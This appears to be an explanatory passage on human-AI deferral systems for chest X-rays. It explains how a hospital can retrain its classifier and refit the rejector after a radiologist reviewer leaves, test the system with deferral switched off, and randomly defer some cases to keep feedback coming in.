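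A classifier trained on the departed radiologist's answers instead of labels may do reasonably well. If her mistakes were random, it could even outperform her, because it would learn her most common answer for each kind of X-ray. But if she regularly mistook one kind of shadow for pneumonia, the classifier would learn to do the same.

The hospital may not need new labels to start retraining, because the original training set for a standard deferral system has a true label for every case, including those the rejector later learned to defer. Engineers can ignore the reviewer's answers and train a plain classifier on that set. They should start from the original pretrained network, not the deployed one.

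New labels are still needed to check the result, and to train the classifier if the cases have changed since the original data was collected. For example, a hospital may have begun to see different patients, and Leitão and colleagues note that fraudsters may change their tactics in response to a detection system.

A hospital can decide whether to retrain the classifier from a modest sample. Suppose a panel labels 400 randomly chosen X-rays from the deferred group and the classifier is right on 55% of them, with a 95% margin of error of about 5 points either way. If a classifier trained without deferral scores 75% on the same X-rays, the existing classifier is clearly at fault. If both score 75%, the hospital can skip retraining and refit the rejector instead. Even if the reviewer's absence was short, the hospital should train a fallback before the next one.

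### Fitting and testing the new system

Once the classifier is ready, the new reviewer should answer a set of labeled X-rays that the classifier did not train on. The set must include X-rays of the kind that the old system kept, because the new reviewer may be better at some of those than his predecessor, and the hospital won't find out if he reads only the kind that used to go to her. The hospital should set aside some of the labeled X-rays for the final test.

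The final test should again measure the classifier with deferral switched off. A new system can match the old one's accuracy simply because the new reviewer is excellent, and it would fail in the same way when that reviewer leaves.

After that, the hospital needs feedback that doesn't depend on the rejector's choices. Mou and colleagues observe that a system that rarely defers can't detect that its reviewer has improved, and they suggest deferring occasionally just to gather results. The hospital could have the new radiologist read a random 2% of the X-rays that the system keeps. If the system keeps 120 X-rays a day, that is two or three extra readings daily, or about 600 over 250 working days. These readings would supply the reviewer answers missing from the records. With independent labels for the same X-rays, the hospital could use them to refit the rejector the next time something changes.
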